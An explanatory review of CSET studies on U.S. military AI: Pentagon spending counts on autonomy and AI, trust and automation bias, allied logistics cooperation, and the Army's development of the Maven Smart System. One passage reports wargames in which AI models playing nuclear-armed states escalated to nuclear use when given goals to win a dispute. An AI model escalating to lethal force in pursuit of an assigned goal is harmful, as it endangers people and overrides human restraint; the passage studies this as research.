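# CSET research on military AI adoption, autonomy and AI-enabled decision-making

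## Counting what the Pentagon spends on autonomy and AI (2020)

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, founded it in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Much of its work is about how governments pay for and use artificial intelligence (AI). The political scientist Margarita Konaev led CSET's first studies of the U.S. military as a research fellow. She later became deputy director of analysis and has since left, according to her CSET profile, *Margarita Konaev*.

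When those studies began, the Pentagon had recently committed itself to AI on paper. Its 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up the same year, had the job of spreading the technology through the services. (In 2022 the Pentagon folded JAIC into a larger digital and AI office.)

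An automated system can only follow fixed rules, while an autonomous system can choose among courses of action to reach a goal. No system is fully autonomous, so autonomy applies to particular functions and comes in degrees. For example, a drone may navigate by itself while its operator chooses the target.

Decision support is software that gathers and interprets data and advises a person, who then decides. Military writers often explain its appeal with the OODA loop, a model that U.S. Air Force colonel John Boyd based on air combat. A pilot observes, orients (makes sense of the situation), decides and acts, then starts again. Whoever completes the loop faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. AI that sorts sensor data speeds up observing and orienting, decision support helps people decide, and autonomy lets vehicles and weapons carry out some actions themselves.

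Public figures on funding for these plans were limited. For fiscal year (FY) 2020, the Pentagon reported $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems and $927 million for AI. The AI figure covered only JAIC and Project Maven, which develops software to recognize objects in images. For FY2021, the Pentagon requested $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI, but it described the autonomy item differently, so it is unclear whether autonomy spending fell by half or the definition changed.

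### How the count worked

In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) tried to build a better estimate of this spending from the bottom up. This "Budgetary Assessment" came out in October 2020 with a companion "Strategic Assessment" of how the spending might affect deterrence and alliances. The estimate drew on the FY2020 budget justification books, in which the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research) explain their research programs to Congress.

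The team looked only at the science and technology (S&T) program, which covers basic research to understand a phenomenon, applied research for a particular use, and advanced research that moves toward field tests and hardware. The count excludes later development and procurement, so it leaves out money the Army spends on buying drones.

The books are organized into program elements, which are divided into projects, which are divided into what CSET calls components. DARPA's program element "Defense Research Sciences", for instance, has six projects and 50 components. The team found 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components across all the books, and searched every description for keywords from two lists.

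The autonomy list has 39 terms, including "unmanned", "robot", "swarm", "human-machine teaming", "predictive" and "algorithm". The AI list is much longer and more technical, with terms ranging from "machine learning" and "computer vision" to "random forest" and "support vector machine", because CSET originally compiled it to find AI papers in the scientific literature. It omits the bare abbreviations "AI" and "ML", which budget writers often use, so the search probably missed a few matches. Of the 2,312 components, 789 matched the autonomy list, 287 matched the AI list and 198 matched both.

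The team converted matches into dollars in three ways. The first adds up the cost of every matching component. The second adds up the full cost of every program element whose own description matches. The third, called the "maximum," starts with the matching program elements, then adds matching projects from elements that did not match, and finally matching components from projects that did not match.

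An invented example shows how much these counts can differ. One $100 million program element mentions machine learning in its description and contains a single $10 million component that also mentions it. Another $100 million program element doesn't mention machine learning in its overall description but contains one $10 million component that does. Counting by component gives $20 million for the pair, counting by program element gives $100 million, and the maximum is $110 million.

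### What the totals hide

The study gives results by service and leaves the grand totals to the reader. Added up, they look like this, in millions of dollars for FY2018–2020:

| | AI, by component | AI, by program element | AI, maximum | Autonomy, by component | Autonomy, by program element | Autonomy, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 1,194 | 896 | 2,227 | 2,873 | 3,982 | 5,735 |
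| Navy | 2,465 | 1,417 | 3,655 | 4,866 | 1,885 | 5,345 |
| Air Force | 642 | 481 | 1,482 | 2,861 | 1,026 | 3,918 |
| DARPA | 1,586 | 3,110 | 4,200 | 4,938 | 7,437 | 8,446 |
| Total | 5,887 | 5,904 | 11,564 | 15,538 | 14,330 | 23,444 |

AI spending comes to about $5.9 billion whether counted by component or by program element, with a gap of $17 million between the two totals. The totals are this close only because errors happen to cancel, so neither method confirms the other. Switching from components to program elements takes $1,048 million off the Navy, $298 million off the Army and $161 million off the Air Force, and adds $1,524 million to DARPA.

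The Navy is the biggest spender on AI research when counted by component, but DARPA is when counted by program element, because the two write their budget documents differently. The Navy had 49 AI components and DARPA had 50, but only one Navy program element matched the AI list, compared with three at DARPA. The difference between methods is larger for autonomy, where the two spend about the same by component but DARPA spends nearly four times as much as the Navy by program element. Any ranking of the services therefore depends largely on the counting method.

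Konaev and colleagues regard the component figures as closest to real spending, though probably too low, because some projects do not break down their costs by component. By these figures, the Pentagon was spending about $2 billion a year on AI-related research and a little over $5 billion on autonomy, with much of the money counted in both totals. The highest estimate for AI, nearly $4 billion a year, is better treated as an upper limit.

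The team also cautioned that the descriptions carry little technical detail, that program managers who know AI is in favor may mention it in descriptions of projects that barely use it, and that each service has its own style. The team was "moderately confident" in the estimates and advised readers to treat them more as a sign of priorities than as accounts. For comparison, it cited a 2019 analysis in which Chris Cornillie of Bloomberg Government identified 222 AI activities in the same year's budget. He used fewer keywords but included the later stages of development that CSET left out.

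The team sorted examples from the program descriptions into unmanned systems, information processing, decision support and targeting. One Navy project aimed to build AI that fuses tactical and national intelligence into a single picture and works out "an optimal response". An Army project sought ways to show the most relevant data to people who must decide quickly. Most of the programs aimed to have machines assist people, and the team saw little sign of an effort to replace them. The team also judged, without counting, that most descriptions leave out safety and security, and it found the word "trust" in very few.

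### Is basic AI research smaller than it looks?

One of the study's two main claims is that its figure for basic AI research is inflated. Counted by program element, basic research gets $3.2 billion in AI money over FY2018–2020, more than applied or advanced research. Nearly all of the inflation comes from three large program elements that matched the AI list but also fund a great deal of other science.

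DARPA's "Defense Research Sciences" is the clearest case. The study puts the whole program at $2.9 billion for FY2018–2024 and its 19 AI components at $483 million for FY2018–2020. Because the periods differ, comparing these totals exaggerates the gap. If spending was level over the seven years, the program averaged about $414 million a year, while its AI components averaged $161 million, or 39 percent of that.

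The assumption seems safe, because the combined budget of the three program elements in the study's appendix stays between $1,009 million and $1,087 million in every year from 2018 to 2024. The tables also allow a same-period check. Subtracting the Navy's and Air Force's shares from the $3,157 million for basic research leaves $1,259 million for DARPA in FY2018–2020, or about $420 million a year, and the AI share is then 38 percent.

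The Navy's program, also called "Defense Research Sciences", is a closer match. Eight of its 15 components matched, and they account for 58 percent of its average yearly funding ($282 million of $486 million). The Air Force's "University Research Initiatives" has $1.15 billion over seven years and no matching components. But its description lists AI as a topic, alongside nanotechnology and sensor networks, so the component count presumably misses some AI funding.

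AI components make up about 42 percent of the three programs' combined cost in FY2018–2020. The claim therefore holds up, since counting the programs' full cost overstates AI spending more than twofold. Counting by component also changes the ranking, with applied research leading at $2.9 billion and basic research falling to $1.7 billion.

The budget books cannot show whether $1.7 billion over three years is too little. Konaev and colleagues find the figure worrying because breakthroughs depend on long-term research. They also cite earlier CSET work suggesting that China's public AI spending leans toward applied research and development, which would make basic research as much an opportunity for the United States as a weakness.

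### How much of the overlap is built in?

The team's other main claim is that more than two-thirds of the AI spending is also spending on autonomy, which leaves little for AI unrelated to vehicles and robots. The team gives software that defends computer networks as an example of what might be underfunded.

The arithmetic is right, but only just. In the study, all of the Air Force's AI funding also counts as autonomy, while the share is 70 percent at DARPA, 67 percent in the Navy and 48 percent in the Army. Weighted by AI funding, these shares average about 68 percent, or $4.0 billion of $5.9 billion. By count, the figure is 69 percent (198 of 287 components). Only about a quarter of the autonomy funding also counts as AI.

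The keyword lists are the weak point because they overlap. The AI list includes "autonomous vehicle", "autonomous system" and "autonomous navigation", and the autonomy list includes "autonomous", so a component that matches any of those phrases counts as both AI and autonomy. The autonomy list also includes "algorithm", which appears in almost any account of machine learning. A project on algorithms for reading medical scans would match both lists even if it involved no autonomous system.

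About 34 percent of all components matched the autonomy list. If the two lists had been unrelated, about 98 of the 287 AI components would have matched it by chance, but 198 did. Part of this strong association is real (the Army's combat vehicle programs plainly use AI to drive), and part is an artifact of vocabulary. The study has no breakdown by keyword, so it doesn't show how large each part is. Rerunning the search without "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive" on one side and the three "autonomous" phrases on the other would make the two parts much easier to estimate.

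Until someone does that, the two-thirds figure is best read as an upper estimate. The inference from "related to autonomy" to "geared toward unmanned systems" is weaker. The team qualifies it with "likely", and a list that counts every mention of an algorithm as autonomy supports it only modestly.

### The request for fiscal year 2027

In 2020, CSET asked the Pentagon to be clearer about its overall funding for autonomy and AI, the overlap between the two, and basic AI research. Six years later, the Pentagon prominently publishes large funding totals but is still vague about the overlap and basic research.

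The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) requests $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Neither figure is comparable with CSET's, because both cover far more than research. Of the $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing platforms and workflows, and $2.3 billion would go to the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, and a related network for coordinating fires. Research and development of AI techniques would get $2.2 billion. That is close to the $2 billion a year CSET found by component, but the definitions differ enough that the match may be a coincidence.

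Most of this money depends on Congress passing a separate reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places all $46.0 billion for computing in that bill, along with the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance" package, which supplies $39.2 billion of the autonomy total. Without those funds, at most $12.5 billion remains for AI and $14.8 billion for autonomy. Breaking Defense (2026) described the plan as a bet on reconciliation. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that in mid-October, two weeks into the fiscal year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems.

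The Pentagon's FY2026 budget request presented autonomy spending better than the previous year's. It asked for $13.4 billion, of which Breaking Defense (2025) listed $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for vessels on the water and $210 million for ground vehicles. But Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money scattered across hundreds of entries, based on a search of the justification documents for words like "autonomous". CSET used the same method in 2020, and it was still necessary five years later.

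The FY2027 request would move much of the money under one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings oversight together for the first time, with $53.6 billion for "all unmanned efforts".

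The Pentagon's briefing slides, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), add $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems to the $53.6 billion, so the smaller figure does not cover all of the "over$74B" requested for drones and defenses against them. The overview book, however, gives $20.6 billion as the total for counter-drone work, including $14.4 billion that is already in the $53.6 billion. Either two different sums both come to $20.6 billion or one of the labels is wrong. Under the overview book's definition, adding $20.6 billion to $53.6 billion counts $14.4 billion twice.

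The AI total has similar problems. One chapter of the overview book describes the $58.5 billion as money for AI and command and control, while another describes it as money for AI alone. DefenseScoop reported in May 2026 that budget documents gave the AI Arsenal $29.5 billion, well short of $46.0 billion. The overview book calls the $46.0 billion a multi-year investment, which may explain the gap. The reconciliation request includes another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified.

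The overview book's budget summary and its chapter on innovation give no figure for the overlap. The chapter counts "advanced autonomous systems" among the things AI money pays for, so adding $58.5 billion to $54.0 billion could count some money twice, as could adding CSET's two totals. It gives a basic research total of $2.1 billion for all fields, down from $2.4 billion in FY2026, but does not separate out AI.

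Congress's auditor, GAO, reported in 2022 that none of the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources and investments involved. For the FY2027 defense bill, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed that the Pentagon's research chief certify research budgets and set standards for adequate science and technology spending. The proposal addresses how much the services spend on research, but would not by itself require anyone to report how much of that spending goes to AI.

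## Trust in machines, escalation and work with allies (2020–2021)

In the companion "Strategic Assessment", Konaev and colleagues examined what the Pentagon might gain from its spending on autonomy and AI. Drawing on military and scientific literature and examples from the same budget books, they sorted the expected benefits into seven capabilities. They then judged which U.S. interests each capability would mainly affect: deterrence, military effectiveness or interoperability, which is the ability of allied forces and their systems to operate together.

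| Capability | Meaning | Main interests affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Processing information, deciding and acting faster than people can | Deterrence, interoperability |
| Precision | Applying force accurately, with less harm to civilians | Military effectiveness |
| Coordination | Getting units, machines and allies to work from a common picture | Military effectiveness, interoperability |
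| Reach | Operating in hostile or inaccessible places | Deterrence |
| Persistence | Performing steadily through dull, dirty or dangerous missions | Deterrence |
| Lethality | Killing power, and the credibility that comes with it | Deterrence |
| Endurance | Withstanding attacks and harsh conditions until the mission is done | Military effectiveness, interoperability |

The pairings are judgments about emphasis, so a missing pairing does not mean there is no effect. For example, the team does not pair speed with military effectiveness, but writes elsewhere that processing intelligence faster helps forces fight.

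### Speed and the North Korean missile

One argument that speed deters is that a country has more to fear from starting a fight it expects to lose at machine speed. Another is that letting machines decide when to fire makes a country's threat harder to take back, which some scholars think makes the threat more believable. In 2020, at least 50 weapon systems worldwide could already engage targets without direct human involvement. Most defended against incoming projectiles, and they generally operated autonomously only when people could not react in time.

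Konaev and colleagues were skeptical of the second part. A threat of automatic reprisal works only if the opponent believes it is automatic, and the opponent can't easily check. The same weapon can often run with more or less human supervision, as the Navy's Aegis air defense system can. Rivals who distrust each other have little reason to believe what the other side says about which mode is on.

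Konaev and colleagues' main example of the risks of speed is a wargame that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran with human players. In the scenario, which lead author Yuna Wong described in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominated the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. According to Konaev and colleagues, the American and Japanese players linked their air defenses and set them to full autonomy to show China their resolve. North Korea then unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan. The defenses engaged the missile but also launched counterbattery fire (fire aimed at the attacker's own weapons) against North Korea, and the crisis escalated.

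The players had chosen the setting with China in mind, but it then determined the response to a different country. In its report on the game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

This was one exploratory game, and RAND recommended playing more scenarios. A game can reveal a path to escalation that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how likely that path is. The result presumably depends on what the designers assumed an autonomous defense would do.

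More recent games, in which AI models play the countries, show how much such assumptions can matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The AI players avoided war in the first version, and again when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. In earlier simulations by Kenneth Payne, tactical nuclear weapons were used 95 percent of the time. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game drive much of the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations. Their games tested AI models as decision-makers, while RAND's tested people who had handed over control of their weapons, so neither result confirms or refutes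 the other.

Another argument is that unmanned systems make crises "more likely but less dangerous", because countries are less likely to use force over a lost drone than over lost lives. Wong's account partly supports this. Her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, and the first human deaths were what "really raised the temperature", but those deaths still occurred. Konaev and colleagues add a scenario in which the U.S. Navy might use unmanned boats as decoys in the South China Sea. A human operator fooled by a decoy may still hold fire to avoid escalation or to keep a position secret, whereas an autonomous system built to engage that kind of target would shoot.

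Speed also causes problems between allies, who make decisions through negotiation and compromise. This takes time that fast systems are meant to save. An ally without similar technology may not be able to keep up, and commanders may then have to divide the mission according to what each country can do.

Konaev and colleagues forecast that two risks would matter more in the near term than machines replacing people. The technology might fall short of expectations, with many projects never working and others reaching units that rarely used them. Inexperienced troops might also misuse systems whose failures they did not understand. Konaev and colleagues called for training on how these systems fail and for wargames about near-term technology.

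The forecast ranks the risks but doesn't measure them, and its categories overlap. In the RAND game, for example, people misjudged what a setting would do, and the machine then acted in their place. Still, the forecast implies that researchers should study users as much as machines.

### Trust that fits the machine

Four months later, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) examined trust from the user's perspective in *Trusted Partners*. They define trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks and goals. The definition covers robots, virtual assistants and decision-support software that runs in the background.

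They divide trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust technology, which varies with age, personality and culture. In one survey of 18,000 adults, 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25 percent in the United States, and younger people trusted it more than older people. If the age gap is generational, the military will grow more trusting as today's recruits rise through the ranks, but if it comes from age itself, commanders will remain warier than the people they command.

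Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. People who are under stress or doing several things at once tend to follow a machine's recommendation even when other signs suggest it is wrong. Learned trust comes from experience. Training can teach users how reliable a system is, or make them so used to it that they stop checking it. Konaev and colleagues see a role for all three kinds of trust in the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

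Trust is hard to measure directly. Some researchers record brain activity or facial expressions, some watch whether people take a system's advice, and others ask people whether they trust it. These measures can give different results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents as everyday assistants, points out that people who say they trust a system may still rely on themselves when they make the final decision.

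A military needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do in the situation at hand. When people trust a system too little, they leave good equipment unused. In one set of simulated exercises, a robotic mule accompanied a squad of soldiers, and participants who saw it make mistakes stayed wary even as its performance improved. Too much trust leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which in a war can mean firing on friendly troops or civilians. So a program that raises trust regardless of what a system can do could make things worse.

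Defense researchers had mostly tried to build trust into systems by making them more transparent, explainable and reliable. Konaev and colleagues call this necessary. A soldier in a convoy of partly driverless trucks, for example, needs to know what those trucks will do when they meet an obstacle.

They give several reasons why it isn't sufficient. The features don't work equally well. Participants understood the robotic mule best when it displayed its intent, its reasoning and the likely outcome, but adding information about its uncertainty didn't increase their trust further, and no display made up for its errors. In another study, a robot's explanations made no significant difference to trust once the robot had proved reliable. Users also differ in how they respond to the same system. When the Army Research Lab sorted people into four groups by traits such as personality and response to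 uncertainty, the groups reacted differently to the same self-driving vehicle. A system that keeps learning may also change after its users have worked out what to expect from it.

RAND estimated that a convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and unmanned trucks behind would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk. But the remaining soldiers in mixed convoys do more of the sensing and deciding, and people with heavier workloads make more automation bias errors, so these soldiers are more likely to trust the trucks too much.

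*Plan-Then-Execute* cites an earlier finding that calibrating trust does not by itself improve decisions made with AI, because the person and the system also need complementary strengths. If both make the same mistakes, knowing exactly how far to trust the system won't correct them.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) still takes the engineering approach. Its model adjusts a machine's autonomy as the mission changes, has people and machines explain themselves to each other, and weighs the confidence of both in joint decisions. The results so far provide a basis for modeling and simulation, but they don't show how soldiers would respond in the field.

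### Eighteen mentions of trust

The evidence that the Pentagon was neglecting the human side is a count of budget components that mention "trust." Konaev and colleagues went back to the FY2020 components and found the word in 18 of the 789 related to autonomy (2.3 percent) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (3.8 percent). The two groups overlap heavily, so most of the 11 may also be among the 18.

The count shows that program managers rarely described their work to Congress in terms of trust, but it is weak evidence of how much research on trust there was. A project can study trust without using the word, and Konaev and colleagues note that many descriptions include related words such as "reliability", "explainability" and "assurance". The count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a whole program. In an article on the same research, CSET describes DARPA's contest between an AI and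 a fighter pilot in simulated dogfights, which the program's manager said was "all about increasing trust in AI". A program like that adds only a component or two to the count, however much DARPA spent on it.

A bigger problem is that the denominator includes all 789 components, many of which presumably fund things like sensors or navigation, where nobody would expect a study of trust. A fairer test would count how many of the components that mention human-machine teaming study the human. The count is a reason to look for a gap, but the best evidence that one exists is the team's reading of the research literature, which had much more on trust in older automation than on trust in AI.

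*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) has since helped to fill that gap. (Lauren Kahn is at CSET.) In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail, in images that hid some of these features. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from a nine-country survey in 2022.

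The cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the tasks that allowed it, compared with 23 percent for the public. Both groups were most likely to change their answer when the advice came from a well-tested AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, though they cannot prove that training was the reason.

Skill could explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so the public's 23 percent does not necessarily show bias. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Separate figures for how often each group switched toward the right answer and toward the wrong one would settle the matter, since the overall switching rate combines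 the two.

On a survey trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. The two groups reported almost the same trust but acted quite differently, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the difference. This supports the warning about measurement in *Trusted Partners*. But viewing a picture of an airplane for a few seconds is very different from the operational conditions under which the 2021 study recommended testing.

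### Starting with logistics

CSET also worried about differences in trust between allies, because commanders from some countries may be more reluctant to use AI than others. In *The Path of Least Resistance* (April 2021), Konaev and Chahal looked for a kind of military AI that allies could realistically work on together, and chose logistics and sustainment. Logistics covers moving and maintaining people and equipment, while sustainment also includes services such as finance, personnel and health care.

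They expected political resistance to most other projects. About 30 countries supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and 61 percent of adults in a 28-country survey opposed their use. Researchers could also object, as Google's employees had over Project Maven. More than 50 AI researchers boycotted a leading South Korean university in 2018 over what they called an AI weapons lab. European governments also wanted more control over their data and less dependence on American technology companies.

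Bureaucracy was another barrier, because allies had no clear point of contact in Washington for work on AI. It was also unclear which forum to use for cooperation. JAIC had started an AI Partnership for Defense with 12 other countries, but a U.S. national commission on AI thought JAIC could not handle the wider problem alone. NATO had large technology gaps between members, and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance suited narrower, highly classified projects. Sharing data posed technical problems too, since each country stored its data in its own formats, contractors kept some of it proprietary, and a shared database would give hackers more ways in.

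Konaev and Chahal argue that logistics avoids the worst of these problems. AI for logistics is technically attainable because much of the work resembles commercial work, such as scheduling repairs or forecasting demand for parts. Data and computing power are easier to provide, mistakes are less serious, and there are clear measures of success. Where privacy rules stop countries from pooling data, techniques such as federated learning let them train a shared model without sharing the raw data.

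They think it is politically feasible because it avoids the "killer robots" debate, and because Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were already investing in it. The British and U.S. armies had worked together on partly autonomous resupply convoys since 2016.

A later survey supports this argument but also makes it less necessary. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support was consistently higher for nonlethal uses than for lethal ones, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The survey did not ask about logistics specifically, but logistics would usually count among the more popular, nonlethal uses. The survey also found that people who object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were not broadly opposed to the other uses.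 This suggests that Konaev and Chahal overestimated the danger that misgivings about autonomous weapons would turn the public against military AI in general.

The strategic argument is that in a war, NATO would have to rush troops and heavy equipment across Europe over incompatible rail networks to defend the Baltic states. In the western Pacific, U.S. forces depend on distant bases in Guam, Japan and South Korea, which are within reach of Chinese missiles and cyberattacks.

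Konaev and Chahal propose four routes to cooperation:

- common standards for sharing and storing nonsensitive logistics data
- joint research and development
- partnerships with private companies in several countries
- the use of AI logistics tools in joint military exercises

The main objection came in July 2026, when The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* argued that AI logistics need uninterrupted data links between sensors, planning software and scattered units. An enemy can jam or spoof the links that guide cargo drones, or break into the software and corrupt its schedules. The algorithms have also learned from stable peacetime data, and war changes supply routes and how fast units use up supplies.

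Some of these weaknesses are specific to China, such as its rigid command structures and lack of war experience since 1979. The technical weaknesses also apply to allied forces, and a database shared by several countries would add to their exposure.

Konaev and Chahal anticipated part of the objection. They distinguish between logistics in controlled, noncombat settings and logistics in contested ones. Their claim that the technology is attainable mostly concerns noncombat settings, but their strategic argument depends on contested ones. The software that allies could most easily build together schedules maintenance at home, while the need Konaev and Chahal describe is to get supplies to the Baltics or the Pacific under fire. The two are partly connected, because better peacetime maintenance leaves more equipment ready when a war starts. Noncombat settings are also vulnerable to hackers.

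Joint exercises are therefore the most valuable of the four routes, provided the organizers cut the data links and check whether units can still find their supplies. Konaev and Chahal wanted exercises to test AI in uncontrolled conditions, where it is known to be brittle.

Nearly 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A United Nations group on autonomous weapons included similar wording in a provisional text in May 2025. Both texts address the problem of trust more than the problem of supply, since a country can follow them by training its own troops without sharing logistics data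 with an ally.

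## How one Army corps adopted AI, and how operators misjudge it (2023–2024)

Soldiers can't use AI systems unless companies are willing to build them, and in 2018 that willingness looked doubtful. Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, and thousands of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive saying "Google should not be in the business of war." Some resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Press coverage treated the protest as a sign of a wider rift between AI engineers and the Pentagon.

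Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) checked that belief with a survey in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at U.S. companies between March and May 2020 and received 160 replies. Of the respondents, 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 7 percent felt extremely negative, as CSET noted in an article on the survey. Respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones, and 59 percent named causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*.

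The survey's 4 percent response rate is low. The respondents resembled the wider group in employer size, type of work and location, but nobody knows whether they shared its opinions. Removing references to defense from the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, which is mildly reassuring. The survey is also compatible with the protest, because at a company as large as Google, a small share of angry employees adds up to thousands of signatures.

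The Pentagon lost a supplier because of the protest, but the program continued. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts that Maven kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance less than seven years after making it.

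CSET also compared what the U.S. and Chinese militaries buy, using procurement records that both published between April and November 2020. The team found 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts and looked at seven uses, from autonomous vehicles to predictive maintenance. The two militaries focused on similar uses, above all vehicles and surveillance. Both bought from many small suppliers, with 249 vendors sharing the American contracts and 102 the Chinese ones.

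The records cover eight months during a pandemic, and many contracts fit none of the seven categories. The counts also depend on which contracts qualify. An earlier CSET study of Chinese records from the same period analyzed 343 AI-related equipment contracts, almost three times as many. In the comparison, neither military seemed to be investing much in AI for command and control, though CSET warned that its method might explain this. Later evidence supports the warning, at least for China. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) found demand for AI decision support systems (AI-DSS), including some for targeting, in requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024.

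### From a 12-hour target pass to a working system

The best-documented American AI-DSS is the Maven Smart System (MSS). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop it. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET, and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and observed one exercise.

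Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work put Marine colonel Drew Cukor in charge of bringing AI into military operations. Kraus reports that special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after a contractor helped them get some value from it. From 2018, Cukor worked with the data company Palantir and others on what became MSS, a single platform for viewing the data and detections.

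Cukor wanted AI to connect intelligence analysts with the people who fire weapons. He found willing partners at the XVIII Airborne Corps in Fort Bragg, North Carolina, which deploys at short notice to crises worldwide. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, led the work. They tested MSS in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*.

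In the first test with live weapons, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile unit destroyed it. Passing the target from the algorithm to the unit took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. By 2024 it took less than a minute, a general from the corps said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. A Bloomberg account, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), describes a test on a summer evening in 2020 with a decommissioned tank and an Army rocket launcher, so it may concern a different trial. Either way, the 743 minutes come from the system's own first attempt, so the drop measures how much MSS improved, not how much faster it is than soldiers working without it.

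To carry out a strike, soldiers have to find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any that are not lawful or valid, rank the rest, assign them to firing units, fire, and check the damage. Before MSS, the Army staff who coordinate fires could not easily access satellite images, and much of the process was manual. MSS gathers data from satellites and other sensors, and its algorithms mark possible targets for an analyst to review. The request then moves digitally up the chain of command and on to a firing unit, and the damage assessment comes back into the same system. MSS also limits what users see according to their role and clearance, which helped NATO members join an exercise in 2023.

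Much of the gain seems to come from moving information. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports Cukor's estimate that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. The software was weaker at recognizing objects. In tests cited by *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*, it was correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the corps.

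### Revising the software every 90 days

The corps and its contractors developed, tested and revised MSS in 90-day cycles timed to the corps's exercises. They used DevSecOps, a practice in which the people who write, secure and run software work together to update it continually. Company engineers sat with soldiers during exercises and deployments, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. Soldiers sometimes switched algorithms off. At other times, when they saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it.

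Such quick changes needed unusual contracts. About 70 percent of the money came through a broad agency announcement, which invites companies to propose research toward a goal instead of specifying a product. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited and replaced the others, and several companies sometimes competed on the same task. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. A separate company tested the software continuously.

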